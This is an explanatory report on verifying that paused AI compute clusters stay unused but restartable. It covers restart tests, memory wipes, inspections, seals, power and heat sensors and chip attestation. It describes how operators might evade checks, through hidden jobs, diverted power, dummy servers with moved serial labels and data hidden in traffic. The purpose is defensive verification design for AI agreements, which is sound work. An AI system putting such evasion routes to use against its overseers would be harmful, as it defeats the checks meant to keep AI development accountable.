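The operator's own records can't prove that a server is idle. CoreWeave warns customers that a program started outside the normal job scheduler can run on a server the scheduler lists as idle, where it competes with the hourly test for the chips and can make the server fail. A restart test can use this competition to detect hidden jobs. If the reference job needs nearly all of a chip's capacity to meet its deadline, a hidden job would slow it down. This works only if the baseline reflects the chips' true speed, since an operator that can finish the reference job in half the allotted time can use the other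 half for hidden work.

A 24-hour test of the whole cluster supplies only about 1 percent of the computing for a 90-day training run. But if the operator could carry a checkpoint from each test to the next, monthly tests over ten years would add up to 120 days of training, enough to complete the run slowly through tests the verifier had approved.

Limiting data makes it harder to run a real training job during the test. The verifier can disconnect the cluster's storage, so that the servers have no checkpoint or real training data, and leave only a low-bandwidth link for the random number and the fingerprints. According to an estimate in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, governments could securely limit bandwidth to 100 kilobits per second within a year. At that rate, loading a two-terabyte checkpoint would take about five years. Someone could still carry a disk into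 the building, so the test also needs physical searches.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a more general limit, which is to check that a data centre's work divides into separate tasks that each use little data and computing. Inference naturally divides this way, and the paper argues that a frontier training run can't, even with algorithms designed to evade the check. A restart test could apply the same principle by restarting the reference job from a new random number every ten minutes, so that nothing useful could accumulate in the declared job. But ten minutes on 16,000 chips is far more computing than a typical inference task uses, so the limits on each task would have to be looser.

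Checks on traffic would guard against the results of undeclared work leaving the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that fingerprint everything entering or leaving a cluster, so that an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprints. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds random challenges in which the operator shows that an output follows from permitted work. The more exactly the verifier can predict the output from permitted work, the less room there is for a hidden message. A restart test is an easy case because the workload is public and the verifier can calculate the expected output itself.

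Data may still remain inside the machines. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to verify that a computer has erased its memory without having to trust the computer. The machine overwrites its memory with values calculated from a number that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for values at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them, so the machine can answer in time only if it stored them. Amodo Design calculates that a processor can do about 40,900 of the necessary operations in one millisecond, while recreating a missing value takes at least 65,536.

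Amodo Design estimates from tests on H200 hardware that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes excluding the disks and could take over 24 hours including them. The disk estimate is based on a one-terabyte drive that slowed to an average of 160 mebibytes a second and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. All the devices have to be wiped at once, or the operator could move data between them.

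Amodo Design expects to reduce the memory it can't wipe to less than one gibibyte. If that much survived on each of the example cluster's 2,000 servers, it would total about two terabytes, enough to store a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says a wipe has to erase more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory to remove checkpoints reliably, and calls the method "maybe impractical".

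A cluster in cold storage avoids much of this problem. Its working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the operator mainly needs to remove the disks before a test and start the servers over the network. The verifier would still have to account for the small permanent memories that hold firmware. A cluster in powered idle keeps its working memory powered, so the verifier would have to rely on a wipe or insist on a complete shutdown after every test.

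## Third-party inspection of a shut-down data centre

If an operator tests a cluster once a year and otherwise keeps it nearly always switched off, a verifier learns about it mainly by visiting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce rules on AI chips, rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Existing inspection procedures are mainly for locating chips and confirming that they aren't in use, so inspectors would have to extend them to judge whether a cluster could run again.

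### The declaration

An inspection begins with a list of what should be on the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would give states 120 days to bring large clusters into declared facilities. A cluster is large if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, a common NVIDIA chip. Each state would register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and the interconnect that joins them, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors could watch the move.

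*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors could check that exported chips are still where US rules allow them to be. Before the visit, the company sends its inventory, a map of the racks, shipping records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will show the inspectors round. An operator claiming that a shut-down data centre is ready to restart would also need to list its spare parts, coolant tests, known faults and the people it would need for the restart.

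The register in the MIRI draft can't show how many chips still work, because it counts broken chips as functional until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. This rule prevents a state from reporting 500 good chips as broken and using them elsewhere, but it also means that a cluster could lose half its chips to corrosion while the registered total stayed the same. A readiness inventory would have to record each server's condition separately.

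### Counting chips and spotting dummies

In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, on-site inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory and take timestamped photographs. In the example cluster they could check every server, since four teams spending two minutes on each label could read all 2,000 in about 17 hours.

However, labels are easy to move. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that three men staged thousands of non-working replica servers in Southeast Asia after sending the real ones to China. Before a US Commerce Department inspection, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from the site's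 law firm. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the guides' credentials, look for tampering with labels and probe the equipment to confirm that it works. They suggest attestation from a chip that is switched on as a stronger check. During a shutdown, inspectors can't use any check that needs power, except in an agreed test, but they could still open a random sample of servers and look for the chips inside. If 5 percent of the servers were fake, a sample of 59 would very probably include at least one, as in a restart test. But looking inside wouldn't reveal dead chips, which usually look the same as working ones.

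The verifier could also ask the operator to send out some chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office, which would show that they were probably still in the country. A laboratory could then test the chips, giving some evidence of readiness without switching on the cluster. A rival's laboratory might also take them apart to study them, so an operator would probably insist on a neutral one.

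### Disconnecting the power

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes unplugging either a whole data centre from its main and backup power supplies or only the AI servers. Unplugging the whole building would also stop any other computers in it, so the paper recommends keeping AI chips in separate facilities. Operators could go further and stack the chips on a table, which would make it obvious that they were not in use but add weeks of reassembly to a restart.

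In the example cluster, electricians would disconnect the cable to each rack, test it for voltage and lock the circuit breaker open. Inspectors would watch them do this and would also trace the wiring from the generators and backup batteries, because a cluster without a grid connection can still run on diesel.

In cold storage, the dehumidifiers and other preservation equipment have to stay on, and they use about 100 kilowatts, enough to run ten servers with 80 chips in total. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the draft's limit for a single training run, 10²⁴ calculations. At that rate, 80 would take about five months. Low electricity use therefore doesn't prove that the chips are idle, and inspectors also have to confirm that the building's supply can't reach the racks. Humidity records may help too, since the air would probably become damp if an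 operator diverted power from the dehumidifiers.

### Sealing racks and cables

A seal is a numbered tag, wire or strip that is hard to remove and replace without leaving a trace. Scher and colleagues quote a figure of more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities under the IAEA.

In the example cluster, inspectors could put one seal on the door of each of the 250 racks and another on its disconnected power cable. At three minutes a seal, one team could check all 500 in 25 hours. Network cables, coolant valves and crates of spare servers would need additional seals.

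Both sides have reason to distrust the seals, since the operator could copy them and the verifier could hide a listening device in one. For monitoring devices, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that both sides vet the equipment and that inspectors routinely examine a random sample of the tamper-evident enclosures. A similar approach might work for seals. The verifier could bring 1,000, and the operator could choose 500 at random to take apart.

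### Checking the condition of the cluster

Inspectors can learn a fair amount without switching on a server. They can read the nitrogen pressure in drained racks, look for corrosion, send water from the building's cooling loop to a laboratory, and watch staff run the pumps. They should count spare parts by type, because spare fans cannot replace failed power supplies. A reserve of 130 spare servers would also contain 1,040 chips, so those servers should be listed in the register and kept under seal.

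Inspectors need to check that recorded maintenance was done and that all maintenance was recorded. An inspector might choose an entry at random, such as a new fan in rack 17, and check whether the fan is there. The inspector could then choose a repaired part in the hall and look for its entry. The second check can find work that the operator left out of the records, which may be more revealing than a recorded repair that was never done.

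Interviews can give inspectors information that isn't in the records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests regular face-to-face interviews because a state that is cheating might stop employees from contacting inspectors. To check whether the site can restart, inspectors could ask engineers separately who would refill the cooling system, how long it took last time and whether the people who did it still work there. If their answers about how long it took differ by weeks, the promised restart time is doubtful.

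The same observation can support one claim strongly and the other weakly or not at all:

| What inspectors find | Support for non-use | Support for readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers match, and opened servers contain chips | Chips probably haven't moved to a secret site | The chips are present but may not work |
| Power cables are disconnected and their seals are intact | Strong | None; reconnecting them takes time |
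| Rack seals are intact | Strong, if the seals are hard to copy | Weak: nobody has taken parts out or maintained them |
| All network switches and cables are present | None | Moderate; they still need a test |
| Drained racks hold nitrogen at the right pressure | Moderate: the servers would overheat without coolant | Moderate: the pipes don't leak |
| Spares are present and in good condition | None | Moderate |
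| Maintenance records match the equipment | Weak | Moderate |
| Staff give consistent accounts in separate interviews | Moderate | Moderate |

In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, inspectors finish with a report on the chips they checked, any discrepancies, the company's explanations or proposed corrections, and whether further investigation is needed. For a paused cluster, the report should give separate conclusions on non-use and readiness, because a single "pass" could hide that the inspectors were sure nobody had used the chips but didn't know whether the chips still worked.

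### When monitoring is inadequate

The MIRI draft would normally let approved AI work continue under on-site monitoring. If its technical body decides that the available methods can't rule out forbidden work, the hardware "must be powered off, and its non-operation continually verified". In-person inspectors could verify that the hardware stays off, or the body could approve another method.

Using only inspectors to watch a shut-down data centre around the clock would be expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one inspector on site at all times takes about five people, allowing for time off. Keeping two there would take ten people. At $250,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million a year, more than 30 times the example cluster's electricity bill in cold storage. Scher and colleagues mention the two resident inspectors at each US nuclear power plant as a precedent, but two people can't watch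 a site around the clock.

The shutdown could also last for years. Scher and colleagues estimate that chip-security features good enough for remote monitoring are two to five years away, and manufacturers would then have to produce new chips or retrofit old ones. The power-off clause doesn't require anyone to keep the chips in working order during that time.

The *Mechanisms* catalogue, which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, supports the view that the basic steps are feasible. It rates three measures as highly feasible: a chip register within a year, joint control of what enters and leaves a data centre within two years, and tamper-evident chips, including seals and packaging, within one to five years. It warns that basic serial numbers are not secure against a determined cheater. It also suggests that more physical access can often make up for the lack of better technology.

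*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that a complete shutdown is reliable even when other monitoring leaves doubt. Once the chips are in a controlled facility, the operator can cut power to all of them from a single point. Of the eight proposals the paper compares, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand when they suspect a violation. Only the MIRI draft includes moving chips into monitored facilities.

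This is weaker support for the draft than it appears, because Koopmanschap and Barten take their system of controls from the draft, assume that states carry it out successfully, and leave aside legal objections and the problem of how the United States and China would check each other. They are much less confident about finding undeclared chips. If a state actively hides a facility, they think nobody can rule out one with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A secret copy of the 16,000-chip example cluster would fall within that range.

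Inspecting the declared cluster more thoroughly wouldn't help find the copy. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the early 1990s partly because it focused on inspecting facilities.

The draft, the catalogue and the taxonomy all define success as states being able to prevent or detect violations, so a data hall would meet their criteria even if all its chips were ruined. Anyone who wants the pause to be reversible has to add maintenance to a system designed without it.

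### Maintenance under seal

An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a rack, and therefore that nobody has repaired anything inside it. The same problem arose at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site.

Inspectors can avoid some of the conflict by choosing carefully what to seal. Crews can run dehumidifiers, circulate the building's water and charge backup batteries without opening a rack. They can also maintain the nitrogen pressure if the gauges and valves are outside the rack doors. Storage machines without AI chips can stay unsealed so that staff can verify the checkpoints, as long as the network to the AI servers remains disconnected.

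The agreement could also leave the rack doors unsealed and seal only the power cables. Technicians could then work whenever they liked, but they could carry chips out, so the verifier would need to control the exits instead. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh, or in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving the site. AI chips would be harder to catch at the exits than missiles, because a single chip fits in a bag while a missile needs a large truck.

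Supervised maintenance seems the most practical way to handle work inside sealed racks. The operator would tell the verifier in advance which racks it wants to open and why. Inspectors would check the old seal, photograph it and cut it, then watch the technicians work with the power still disconnected. They would record the serial number of every part that went in or came out, and make sure the operator replaced chips one for one instead of adding more. At the end they would fit a new seal and enter its number in the register.

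If each rack needed an hour of upkeep once a year, inspectors could open about 63 racks every quarter, and four teams would finish in two working days. The hour is a guess, but routine upkeep would probably be practical even if each rack took several hours.

Replacements would be less regular. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the example cluster would need about 72 replacements a year. Chips that are off probably fail less often than those in the study. But nobody would notice most failures until a restart test, so inspectors might see almost no replacements for months and then dozens in a week.

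The MIRI draft could hinder these repairs. It bans salvaging parts from broken AI hardware without permission, so an operator repairing ten servers with power supplies from an eleventh might have to apply first. Failed chips would go into a sealed crate until inspectors could oversee their destruction. If the manufacturer no longer sold the old model, the replacements might be faster, and replacing chips one for one would slowly make the cluster more powerful. A limit on total computing power would deal with this better than a limit on the number of chips.

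Some repairs can't wait for an inspector. The draft lets states move chips in an emergency if they report the move as soon as practicable, and inspectors then verify it. A similar rule could let staff open a leaking rack, provided they kept the broken seal, filmed the repair and left the power disconnected. Frequent emergencies should make the verifier suspicious.

Sometimes the best way to preserve the hardware also weakens the evidence of non-use. Keeping coolant in the racks would cut the example cluster's restart time from 40 days to 27, but racks filled with coolant could be put to secret use much sooner than racks filled with nitrogen. An operator who fears a rival's breakout would prefer to keep coolant in its own racks, while the rival would prefer them filled with nitrogen. They disagree about how quickly the cluster should be able to restart, which better seals can't resolve.

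### Managed access

Checking that a machine can be restarted tends to require a closer look than checking that it is not in use. Inspectors can confirm that a power cable is disconnected without learning much about the machine it powers. To judge whether the machine would work, they have to look inside it and read its fault records, which might reveal details useful to a competitor.

Managed access limits what inspectors can see and do. The operator and the verifier agree on a route, cover equipment that has no bearing on the inspection, and decide which instruments the inspectors may bring. Staff accompany the inspectors, and both sides review photographs before anyone takes them off the site. If an instrument's reading would reveal too much, an information barrier could release only a pass or fail result.

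The MIRI draft lets sensitive sites give foreign inspectors less physical access in exchange for more automated checks. It also forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from facilities where they review training runs. Scher and colleagues think special treatment for sensitive sites would make the agreement easier for militaries and intelligence agencies to accept, but warn that other parties might see it as unfair.

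An agreement also needs a rule for racks that the operator refuses to open. For a readiness claim, inspectors could count every server in such a rack as dead. Since 1,800 working servers should be enough to keep the example operator's promise, it could refuse access to 25 racks, or 200 servers, as long as all the others worked. For a non-use claim, the cautious assumption is that all 200 are running. That would be 1,600 chips drawing about two megawatts, and the verifier would need other evidence, such as disconnected power cables, to rule that out.

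Wasil and colleagues expect that a state's willingness to accept intrusive inspection will depend partly on how much it distrusts other states and how seriously it takes the risks from AI. Distrust makes inspection more valuable but also harder to agree on.

### Choosing the inspectors

The ratings below are judgements about a typical case, and a particular organisation could do better or worse.

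| Inspector | Expertise | Independence | Risk of espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hired auditor | High if it employs cooling and network specialists | Low: the operator pays it | Low, apart from leaks to competitors |
| Embedded evaluator | High on AI models, probably low on pumps and power | Medium: the operator controls its access | Medium, because it sees a lot over a long time |
| National regulator | Mixed; often short of staff | High towards the company, low towards its own government | Low |
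| International inspectors | Potentially high, but a new body would have to recruit them | High if no single state controls the body | Medium to high |
| Rival-state inspectors | High if the rival has its own AI industry | High towards the operator, but the rival has its own interests | Highest |

A company-hired auditor would probably satisfy a bank or an insurer, but a rival state would want more assurance. An honest audit team can still fail if senior people in its own company are helping the party under inspection. In the dummy-server case, the first inspectors the defendants allegedly deceived were the server manufacturer's own auditors, and one of the accused was a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer.

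Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government accredit private auditors to make them more independent. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, lacks the resources to inspect everything itself. No accreditation system exists yet, and a rival state would have little reason to trust US-accredited auditors.

Evaluators already work inside AI companies, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. They could notice things a visitor might miss, such as that a team had been reassigned or that staff were still meeting about a supposedly paused project. But their experience is in testing AI systems, so they would need help to judge whether a pump has seized.

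The MIRI draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for training runs above a certain size. Either side can withhold approval, which gives both strong assurance that the compute is not being used. Applying the same rule to maintenance would be dangerous, because a rival could let the cluster decay by refusing to have the racks opened. A safer rule would approve routine maintenance automatically after a set period, perhaps two weeks, unless an international body upheld an objection.

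Alternatively, inspectors from the rival state could check the power cables and the outside of the racks, while international specialists opened the servers and reported only how many were in good condition. The rival would choose which racks the specialists opened, so the operator couldn't steer them towards the best ones. The rival would still have to trust the specialists' conclusions, and the operator would have to trust the specialists not to pass on what they saw.

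## Remote monitoring of power, heat, traffic and equipment condition

Sensors can cover the months between inspections, and they cost far less than keeping inspectors on site. Data centres already have many suitable ones, such as electricity meters, coolant thermometers and security cameras. These give good evidence that a cluster isn't training, but it is harder to show that the cluster still could train, because sensors have little to measure when it is switched off.

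### Power readings for the example cluster

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The rack's power distribution unit, which works like a large power strip, gave one power reading a minute. The server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and typically 7.92 kilowatts while training a model with a 13-billion-parameter language component. In a stress test it peaked at 8.48 kilowatts, below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts.

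The measurements don't include a server that is plugged in but switched off. Such a server still powers a small management controller that lets staff check and start the machine remotely. The table uses an assumed 50 watts for this and scales all its figures up to the example cluster.

| State | One server | Rack of eight | All 2,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plugged in, switched off (assumed) | 0.05 kW | 0.4 kW | 0.1 MW |
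| Idle | 1.86 kW | 14.9 kW | 3.7 MW |
| Training | 7.92 kW | 63.4 kW | 15.8 MW |
| Stress test, maximum | 8.48 kW | 67.8 kW | 17.0 MW |

The network, storage and building cooling would add to these figures, but the liquid-cooled servers in the example would draw a little less than the Brookhaven machine, which used fans.

To detect suspicious power use in a running cluster, a verifier must first predict how much power the cluster should draw. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) found that predictions based on manufacturers' ratings were wrong by 27 to 37 percent, while a model fitted to measurements was wrong by 11.5 percent on average. In the example cluster, 11.5 percent of the training power is 1.8 megawatts, so someone could hide a job running on about 230 servers within that error. When the cluster is off, the expected reading is close to zero, which leaves much less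 room to hide a job.

### What near-zero power can and can't show

In cold storage, the dehumidifiers and other preservation equipment use about 0.1 megawatts, or 876 megawatt-hours a year. If the operator secretly diverted a year of that electricity to the servers, the whole cluster could train for 2.3 days. A 90-day run would need about 34,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 40 times as much. The verifier should still leave a margin, because chips do more computing per unit of electricity when they run slowly.

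Small-scale use is harder to rule out. Two servers hold 16 H100s, the number above which the MIRI draft treaty counts a cluster as large, but draw only about 16 kilowatts. The dehumidifiers' power use could easily vary by that much between a dry week and a wet one, so a meter at the site boundary might miss two running servers. A meter on each rack should detect them, because an unplugged rack should draw no power.

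Some simple probability shows why the same reading helps so much less with readiness. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the operator is training in secret on a large scale. A low reading has a 99 percent chance of appearing if the cluster is unused and a 1 percent chance if it is in use, perhaps because someone has tampered with the meter. After a low reading, the chance of secret training falls to

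(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.1 percent.

A low power reading does not show whether a paused cluster can be restarted, because a paused cluster draws no power whether it is healthy or ruined. A verifier who was 80 percent confident that the cluster worked would still be 80 percent confident after seeing the reading.

### Heat, traffic and cameras

Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the coolant provides a second estimate of power:

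heat = coolant flow × specific heat × temperature rise.

The coolant PG25 has a specific heat of about 3.9 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. If 1.6 kilograms flow through a rack each second and carry away all the heat, the coolant warms by about 10°C during training and 2.4°C when all eight servers are idle. One server training alone would warm it by 1.3°C. An operator who bypassed the electricity meter with a cable would also have to falsify the flow or temperature readings. In the example cluster, where the racks are drained, the verifier would check that water in the building's loop returns no warmer than it left.

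Heat from a working cluster also has to leave the building, usually through cooling towers or chillers that look warm in infrared images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, treats satellite and aerial images as a supplement to stronger methods, useful mainly for finding hidden data centres. An image shows only one moment, and the heat from a few servers could easily go unnoticed.

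A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. A lack of traffic on the fibres to the outside world suggests that nobody is sending in training data or taking out results that way, but a cluster that already has its data can train without any outside traffic. Taps on the interconnect reveal more, because training sends model updates across it, and one complete set of updates to a trillion-parameter model is about two terabytes. A lack of traffic there is good evidence that the cluster isn't training as a whole, although it could also mean that the switches are broken.

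Cameras can show someone reconnecting a power cable or wheeling out a server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could start installing cameras immediately if they had access to the buildings. Cameras also help a little in checking that the equipment is ready to restart, because footage can confirm that technicians did the maintenance listed in the records, though it can't show whether a repaired server works.

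### Sensors for the condition of equipment

Evidence of readiness has to come from sensors that measure what damages idle equipment. The verifier could combine several inexpensive kinds:

| Sensor | Location | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature sensors | Room and racks | Risk of condensation or freezing | Damage from before installation |
| Copper and silver test strips | Room air | Corrosive gases | Corrosion inside coolant pipes |
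| Nitrogen pressure gauges | Drained racks | Leaking pipes and seals | Leftover liquid attacking the metal |
| Leak-detection cables | Under racks and pipes | Escaped water or coolant | A slow drip inside a server |
| Battery monitors | Backup batteries | Lost charge and capacity | Faulty switchgear |
| Management controllers | Servers with standby power | Some missing parts and failed power supplies | Most faults in the AI chips |

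The management controllers need electricity, which conflicts with leaving the racks unplugged. A possible compromise is to give each rack a separate supply limited to 500 watts. Eight controllers would need about 400 watts, while a single idle server would need 1.86 kilowatts and trip the limiter. Engineers would have to check that real servers can run their controllers this way, and inspectors would have to seal the limiter.

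Good readings from every sensor show only that the chips have been stored well. To find out whether they work, someone has to switch them on. Periodic wake-ups could test one rack at a time. The power meter would then provide evidence of readiness, because the rack should draw about 63 kilowatts with all eight servers training but about 55 with one dead.

Precise meters might detect a missing chip. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that idle H100s in the Kestrel supercomputer drew 72.5 watts each on average and differed by only a few watts. Removing one from an idle server should therefore lower the server's power draw by roughly 4 percent.

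The verifier has to choose the job that a server runs during a wake-up, because power depends on the work as well as on the hardware's condition. When Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier on the same server with different settings, the server drew 4.68 kilowatts when processing 512 images at a time and 6.26 kilowatts when processing 4,096. An operator could also plug in an electric heater to imitate a working server, so the verifier still needs to check the results of the computation, as in a restart test.

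Running every rack for one hour a year would use as much computing as running the whole cluster for an hour. This would be easy in warm standby if the racks already held coolant. In cold storage, filling all the racks with coolant would take so long that testing a small random sample would be more practical.

### Proving that readings are genuine

The operator physically controls the building and could alter the readings, so the verifier needs a way to detect changes. Each sensor can sign its readings with a secret cryptographic key and include in each one the time, a serial number and a fingerprint of the previous reading. If the operator changes or deletes a reading, the next fingerprint no longer matches. As in a restart test, a fresh random number from the verifier prevents the operator from passing off old readings as new.

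A signature shows which device produced a reading, but not whether the device was measuring the right cable. The verifier can compare the total from the rack meters with the reading from the whole site's meter, after allowing for other equipment. During a visit, inspectors could plug in a 10-kilowatt heater and check that the reading on the right meter rises by 10 kilowatts.

Sensors, like seals, could contain hidden transmitters, so both sides would have to vet them. To avoid the security risks of remote transmission, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do. But if they came every three months, a breakout could go unnoticed for three months, which would use up much of the time available to respond.

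*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper published by MIRI, proposes that the operator send only signed fingerprints of its records of computing work. The verifier can later have a random selection of the records examined in a secure environment that both sides trust. The same method would stop an operator from rewriting power readings afterwards. But a fingerprint doesn't reveal whether the power went up, so to provide an early warning, the sensors would also have to send a prompt signal that the readings had stayed within the agreed limits.

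### Gaps and false alarms

How much a missing reading matters depends on what the operator could have done during the gap. By the MIRI draft's arithmetic, the example cluster would reach the limit for a single training run in about 17.5 hours if its chips were H100s. A one-day gap is therefore serious for a cluster in powered idle. The verifier should also add up shorter gaps, because an operator could train for an hour at a time. A one-day gap matters less in cold storage, where crews would need weeks to fill all the racks with coolant.

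A meter that keeps a running total of energy use can cover some gaps in the remote readings. If the connection fails for ten hours, the preservation equipment should add about one megawatt-hour to the total, while training on the whole cluster would add another 158. The verifier would then only need to confirm that nobody had replaced or bypassed the meter.

A short gap in the power data is usually harmless for judging readiness, but a gap in the temperature data could hide a freezing night that ruined servers still containing water. If the temperature sensors failed in winter, inspectors should examine some of the equipment before relying on readings from before the failure.

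False alarms are inevitable with so many sensors. If each of the 250 rack meters gave a false alarm every five years on average, the verifier would receive about one a week. Suppose each rack also had a temperature alarm that was equally reliable and failed independently. Across all 250 racks, false alarms from both sensors on the same rack would then start within an hour of each other only about once in 440 years. But a lightning strike or faulty software update could set off many sensors together, so the verifier shouldn't treat every double alarm as proof of cheating. It also shouldn't ignore single alarms, since a cheater might have disabled the other sensor.

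*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests responding in stages. The verifier would ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then request more intrusive access if doubt remained. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off the suspect clusters. For a cluster that is already off, the equivalent would be an immediate visit to check that the power cables are still disconnected. The paper also considers partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a state from building up a large violation through many small incidents that it can explain away.

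### Mixed-use buildings and on-site generation

A near-zero power reading is persuasive only if the meter covers the AI servers' whole supply and little else. In a building with other computers, the total reading never gets close to zero. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) measured two ordinary servers, which used 54 and 66 percent of their maximum power while idle. The first drew 251 watts idle and up to 460 watts under load.

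If the example cluster shared its building with 10,000 servers like that one, their power use would range from 2.5 to 4.6 megawatts. That 2.1-megawatt range could conceal about 260 AI servers in training. The operator could also switch off all the ordinary servers while they were idle and use the 2.5 megawatts saved to run more than 300 AI servers, without changing the building's total power use. Separate meters on the AI racks would largely solve this problem, though the verifier would need to check for hidden cables from the rest of the building.

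On-site generation creates a similar problem, because a meter on the grid connection doesn't record electricity from a generator behind it. Running the whole cluster on diesel would be hard to hide. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, the servers alone would need about 95,000 litres a day, or nearly three large road tankers. Cameras at the gate should record those deliveries, but they wouldn't show gas arriving through a pipe. Running only two servers would take far less fuel, and a portable generator could power them. The verifier therefore needs meters on the generators and racks as well as on the grid connection, and should compare their readings with the heat leaving the building.

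### How close the technology is to use

Two of the six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* use devices outside the chips. One uses network taps to record a random sample of the data moving between chips. Trusted computers then check whether the sample matches the work the operator declared. The other relies on analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power, and on repeating part of the declared work. If the sensors show more computing than the declarations can account for, the operator may be running something in secret.

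The paper gives no deployment date for either layer. Both could probably be added to existing chips, but the paper predicts that operators will be able to get around them until research and infrastructure have made substantial progress. The strongest taps would need changes to proprietary hardware next to the chips, and nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from the recorded data that a cluster ran only the declared program. The sensor layer's power readings alone don't show how much work a chip has done, because its useful output can range from less than 1 percent of its theoretical maximum to around 90 percent. If the verifier assumes high efficiency, an honest operator with slow software may be unable to account for all its chips' time.

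In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that identifying a job from its power use would probably be difficult if a state is trying to deceive the verifier, but might be feasible with temporary access to the operator's code.

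Researchers have since started to test parts of these layers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre's power as a constant overhead plus the changing demand of its AI chips. In its standard case, the meter takes 20 readings a second, fast enough to capture rhythms that one-minute readings would miss. The model assumes that the power supplies and any energy storage between the chips and the meter pass these changes on unaltered, but an operator with large batteries could smooth them out.

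Sensors closer to the chip would avoid much of this smoothing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an NVIDIA H200 NVL chip, taken with equipment from Amodo Design. The associated recordings include training hidden inside a job declared as answering users' requests, which is a much better test than telling honestly declared jobs apart. One set of recordings has ten million readings a second. At that rate and two bytes a reading, the example cluster's 16,000 chips would produce 320 gigabytes a second, so the devices would have to analyse most of the data where they collect it or record only brief samples.

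Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway for network taps that would use passive fibre splitters and would not need a processor that both sides trust. The gateway is also meant to remove messages hidden in the timing of data or in the labels attached to it. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap enough to try before any agreement exists.

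A cluster in cold storage needs much less monitoring than a running one, because the verifier only has to know whether the racks are drawing power. Ordinary meters and cameras can already measure that, and the main technical gap is protecting them from tampering by a state. The verifier needs to identify what the chips are computing when they are on, including during the wake-ups that provide the best evidence that the cluster can be restarted.

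## Attestation and remote locks

During a wake-up, an AI chip can supply part of the evidence through attestation, a signed statement identifying the device and the software it is running. Similar cryptography can lock a chip so that it computes only with someone else's permission. A lock would make a secret restart harder, but whoever held the key could also delay or prevent a legitimate one.

### One attestation, step by step

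Attestation depends on a secret inside each device. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, describes a device that signs statements with its own private key, which stays inside the device. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that this key belongs to a genuine device.

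In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user sets out the process for the company's Hopper chips, which include the H100. In simplified form:

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number for use only once.
2. The operator's software passes the nonce to the chip.
3. A small processor on the chip supplies measurements of the firmware and driver. A measurement is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
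4. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce with its private key.
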